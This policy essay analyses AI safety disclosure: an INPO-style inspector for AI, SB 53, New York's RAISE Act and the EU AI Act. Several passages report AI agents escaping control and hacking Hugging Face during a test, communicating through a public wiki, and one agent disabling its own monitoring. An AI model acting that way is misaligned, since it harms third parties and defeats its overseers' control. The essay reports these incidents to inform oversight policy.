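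AI has verifiers, including METR and the American and British government institutes, but they are small. INPO has about 375 staff and 22 members, and its annual budget is about $110 million, or roughly $5 million a member. Its total budget is about eleven times that of the American AI institute. Frontier developers could easily afford a body of INPO's size. It would be harder to find several hundred people who understand frontier models and don't already work for the companies they would inspect.

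Regulation is a weaker background threat for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The FAA can ground a pilot and the NRC can shut down a reactor, but no American agency licenses frontier models, so none can revoke a licence. The prospect of stricter rules is a less reliable threat than an existing regulator because companies can hope the next election will remove it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

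NASA can protect pilots by removing their names from reports because there are so many pilots. In February 2026, it received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots, so a report without a name could have come from any of thousands of people. Removing names protects companies much less when only a handful train frontier models. It would work better for their employees, because a large developer has enough engineers that one could report without being identified. NASA's method could therefore suit an intermediary that takes reports from individual staff, even if it fails to hide which company they work for.

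One advantage of having only five companies is that an intermediary could investigate every serious report they submit, whereas NASA has to choose which of the more than 100,000 reports it receives each year to examine closely.

AI also changes too quickly for a routine like INPO's. A reactor stays much the same between visits, and inspectors have had decades to learn how reactors fail. An AI developer may replace its best internal model several times in two years. INPO's continuous monitoring would suit AI better than its visits, but it depends on standard measurements that every plant reports monthly. AI companies haven't agreed on standard measures of how much of their code people review or how often their agents evade monitoring. INPO's difficulty with the startups suggests that its standards may not transfer easily even to a new kind of reactor.

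The value of AI companies' secrets is probably the biggest obstacle to an AI version of INPO. An engineer from one nuclear plant can inspect another because most of what makes a plant safe wouldn't help a competitor take its customers. INPO excludes information that would help, such as data on power markets. If Google lent an engineer to inspect Anthropic for 18 months, the engineer would return knowing research methods that might be worth billions of dollars. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent inspectors, or people who agreed not to work for a developer for some time afterwards, and it would lose some of the up-to-date expertise that makes INPO's inspections so good.

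Finally, AI developers don't depend on each other's safety as clearly as nuclear companies do. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks had less reason to police one another before the 2008 crisis because the public considers finance essential and wouldn't abandon it after a failure. They also point out that regulated prices limited what a nuclear company could gain by taking risks. More than a billion people use AI, and the company with the best model can earn enormous profits, so in both respects AI looks more like banking. A moderate accident at one developer might send its customers to a rival. Only an accident bad enough to threaten the whole industry would put AI companies in the position of the nuclear utilities in 1979.

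## What changes when disclosure becomes law

American nuclear companies inspect one another under a regulator that can shut them down. The United States had no safety law specific to AI developers until California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. That law is much milder than nuclear regulation and mainly requires companies to publish some information and file some confidentially. As of December 2026, frontier developers also have duties in the European Union, and a New York law will bind them from 1 January 2027. No US federal statute requires them to disclose safety information.

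### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the act's duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

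A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

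Developers give other information in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain any of these reports through a records request.

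A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the original for five years. This rule is stricter than what METR could get in its four-company pilot, where some details were removed without a note. But METR had seen the originals, and the act doesn't assign anyone to compare them with the published versions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

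The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### New York and Europe

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. According to Davis Polk's summary, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report incidents. One difference that could become important is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), whereas in California an agency can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

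The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Act another way.

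| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Published | Framework; report with each new model | Framework; whether outsiders assessed the model | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to reduce risk |
| Confidential | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Filings with the regulator, including on internal use | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
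| Redaction | Allowed for listed reasons, with an explanation | Allowed for sensitive information | Public summaries can omit trade secrets; the regulator gets the full framework |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

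Europe relies much more on the regulator and less on the public than California does. A European official can read a full report on a model's risks, while an ordinary reader may get only a summary. California does more for the ordinary reader, but its officials have no routine right to see the evidence behind what a company publishes. The EU also covers more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that every current state bill reserves "catastrophic" for events with dozens of deaths or about a billion dollars of damage, while the European rules extend to disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights.

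### A federal rule that lasted less than fifteen months

The United States once had a national reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department, but not the public, about the training run, how they protected the weights and how the model did in safety tests. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

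In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The voluntary White House commitments outlasted this mandate, which depended on one president's signature. A state law is harder to undo, and California adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Federal action could still override state laws. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state laws. Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws the year before. California's act gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, and also lets the state accept federal incident reports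 in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

### What legislators copied and what they added

In the act's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that published safety frameworks were already an "industry best practice", but added that some developers' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. CSIS compared six state bills with the European code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposed model law. Under all nine, developers are to write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce risks. Companies had promised nearly all of this in Seoul, before any of the state laws passed.

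Legislators added deadlines, penalties, confidential reports on internal use, a duty to report incidents, and protection for some whistleblowers. They also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 late and defended the delay by calling the release experimental. Under the California act, the report is due by the time a company makes a model available to a third party for use. The act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google could have tried a similar argument, but it would have had to persuade a court that this was the main purpose of a release to the general public.

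The act requires a large developer to keep the promises in its framework, but lets it replace them by publishing different ones. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, when the act was already in force. The act does require a developer to tell the public what it changed and why, which Anthropic had done anyway.

The state can fine a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one. Most published frameworks were already weak before the law took effect, as their grades showed, and companies now have a legal reason to keep them that way. A regulator could counter this incentive by setting a minimum level of detail. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and the other contributors treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make.

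### The first big incident fell outside the law

The California act had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

The reason lies in the act's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

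- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

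Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the last item might have applied, and a lawyer could dispute whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking was designed to provoke what they did, whether they deceived OpenAI or simply went unnoticed, and how much the attack showed about catastrophic risk. The European code comes closer to covering the attack because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and these agents ran on experimental ones.

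*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The public therefore learned through voluntary disclosure about an event that the law had missed, though it helped that Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the act, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This duty would fill a gap, because the 15-day reporting period now starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that watches its agents less closely has less to report. But OpenAI's definition of this conduct is narrow. It would probably not cover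 the agents that used a public German wiki as a message board, since the wiki held little that was confidential, or an agent that switched off its own monitoring inside the company.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024.

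### Enforcement, and what it does to candour

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then served the company with an investigative subpoena. Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, its AI act. The most prominent enforcement action against a frontier developer so far therefore leads with laws that California could have used without passing SB 53.

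During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one side's claims in a recent lawsuit. Johnson (2026) had asked OpenAI for its response but had none to report in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

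If the allegation is right, OpenAI was more open with people who couldn't punish it. It let METR's team spend six days on site and publish a detailed account of what the agents did, whereas anything it gives the attorney general could become evidence against it. American aviation avoids this problem by sending reports to NASA rather than to the regulator. But METR investigated only one incident, by invitation, and it took an official with legal power to obtain a count of all the incidents.

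The suit could also make companies more careful about what they publish. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. A company that had said less would have given the state fewer statements to check. Bommasani and colleagues expected developers with sound practices on record to face less risk of lawsuits, and that may still hold for companies whose statements are accurate. A company that isn't sure its statements are accurate is safest writing less or writing more vaguely.

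It is too early to tell whether published documents have become more or less informative. Most of the Future of Life Institute's grades for information sharing fell around the time the California act took effect, but that is weak evidence of the act's effect, since several of the companies are based in China or Europe. Twelve companies had already published frameworks by then, so those frameworks can't be credited to the act.

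Outsiders also can't see how many incidents companies have reported to the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the governor and the legislature, with totals and no company names. A low total could mean that little went wrong, or that most of what went wrong, like the Hugging Face attack, fell below the reporting threshold.

### Did voluntary practice build the law or delay it?

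Voluntary disclosure arguably prepared the way for legislation. Companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023 and promised more of them in Seoul in 2024, and California passed a law requiring them in 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable accountability. Legislators didn't have to invent a new kind of document, and developers could hardly say it was impossible to produce. CSIS finds that modest bills based on industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

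The same finding supports a less flattering reading, that companies used their voluntary practices to set the limits of the law. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on computing providers as well as developers and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The industry fought it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which followed a year later, gained a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025, but the final text left it out. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition and cut its maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the California bill to technology industry lobbying.

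SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had happened yet. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack much better than what was left after these concessions, and Wiener now says the state should have kept to his original draft.

There is some evidence of delay at the federal level too. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for government review before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Companies already had voluntary testing agreements with the government, which may have made a compulsory scheme look less urgent, but the administration already opposed heavy regulation.

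Neither reading explains everything. The state laws included security measures that Anthropic's model law left out, so companies didn't write all the terms. Illinois has approved a bill requiring outside evaluation, which the big developers hadn't made a routine practice. Voluntary practice also doesn't explain the timing of the push for stronger rules in 2026, since OpenAI and Newsom both acted after a public incident.

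If voluntary practice helps bring about laws, the auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord should make it easier for legislators to require audits next year. If it delays them instead, the companies will cite those auditors as the reason no requirement is needed.

### The case for trust with verification

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked experts for the report that SB 53 draws on. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argued that voluntary norms had not emerged on their own. They found the industry systematically opaque about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and what happens afterwards. But they didn't want the government to design safety practices itself, because companies have much of the expertise and the science is immature.

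The experts proposed a "trust but verify" approach. The government would set clear standards for what companies must publish. Independent evaluators would then check the companies' claims, with legal protection so that a developer couldn't sue them for testing its models in good faith. A system for reporting harmful events would catch what the tests miss, and existing regulators could act on many of those reports without new powers. The experts also wanted the state to revise its thresholds as the technology changes, and to choose its first rules carefully because early choices are hard to reverse.

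California followed much of this advice. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the publication duties as applying it. But the state adopted the advice on trusting developers' disclosures more fully than the advice on verifying them. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

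Ziosi and the other contributors defend this as a first step. A government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed, so they want the law to produce evidence for better laws later. They accept that California needs stronger evaluators and fuller incident reports. Some of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. Another contributor works for the state office that receives incident reports. All three did the work before they moved, but their moves show how few people with this expertise have no ties to the developers or the government.

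### What the law still leaves to companies

Several kinds of information remain wholly or partly voluntary in December 2026:

- **Escapes that hurt nobody.** California requires a report only if the model deceived its developer and the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control may not qualify.
- **The evidence behind a summary.** A developer in California has to summarise its risk assessments, but it can keep the test data, the methods and its staff's disagreements to itself.
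- **Details of internal use.** The quarterly summaries cover whatever assessments the company chose to make. They needn't include the specific figures that Charnock and colleagues want, such as the share of training code that humans review.
- **Plans for a training run.** In Europe, a developer must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. American developers can keep such plans private.
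- **The contents of training data.** A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about the data behind their generative AI, and the EU requires a public summary. Companies still decide whether anyone outside can inspect the data itself.
- **Access for outsiders.** California and New York leave this to the developer.
- **Warnings to rivals.** A developer that finds a new jailbreak or a new kind of agent misbehaviour has no general duty under these laws to tell other developers, even if their models have the same weakness.
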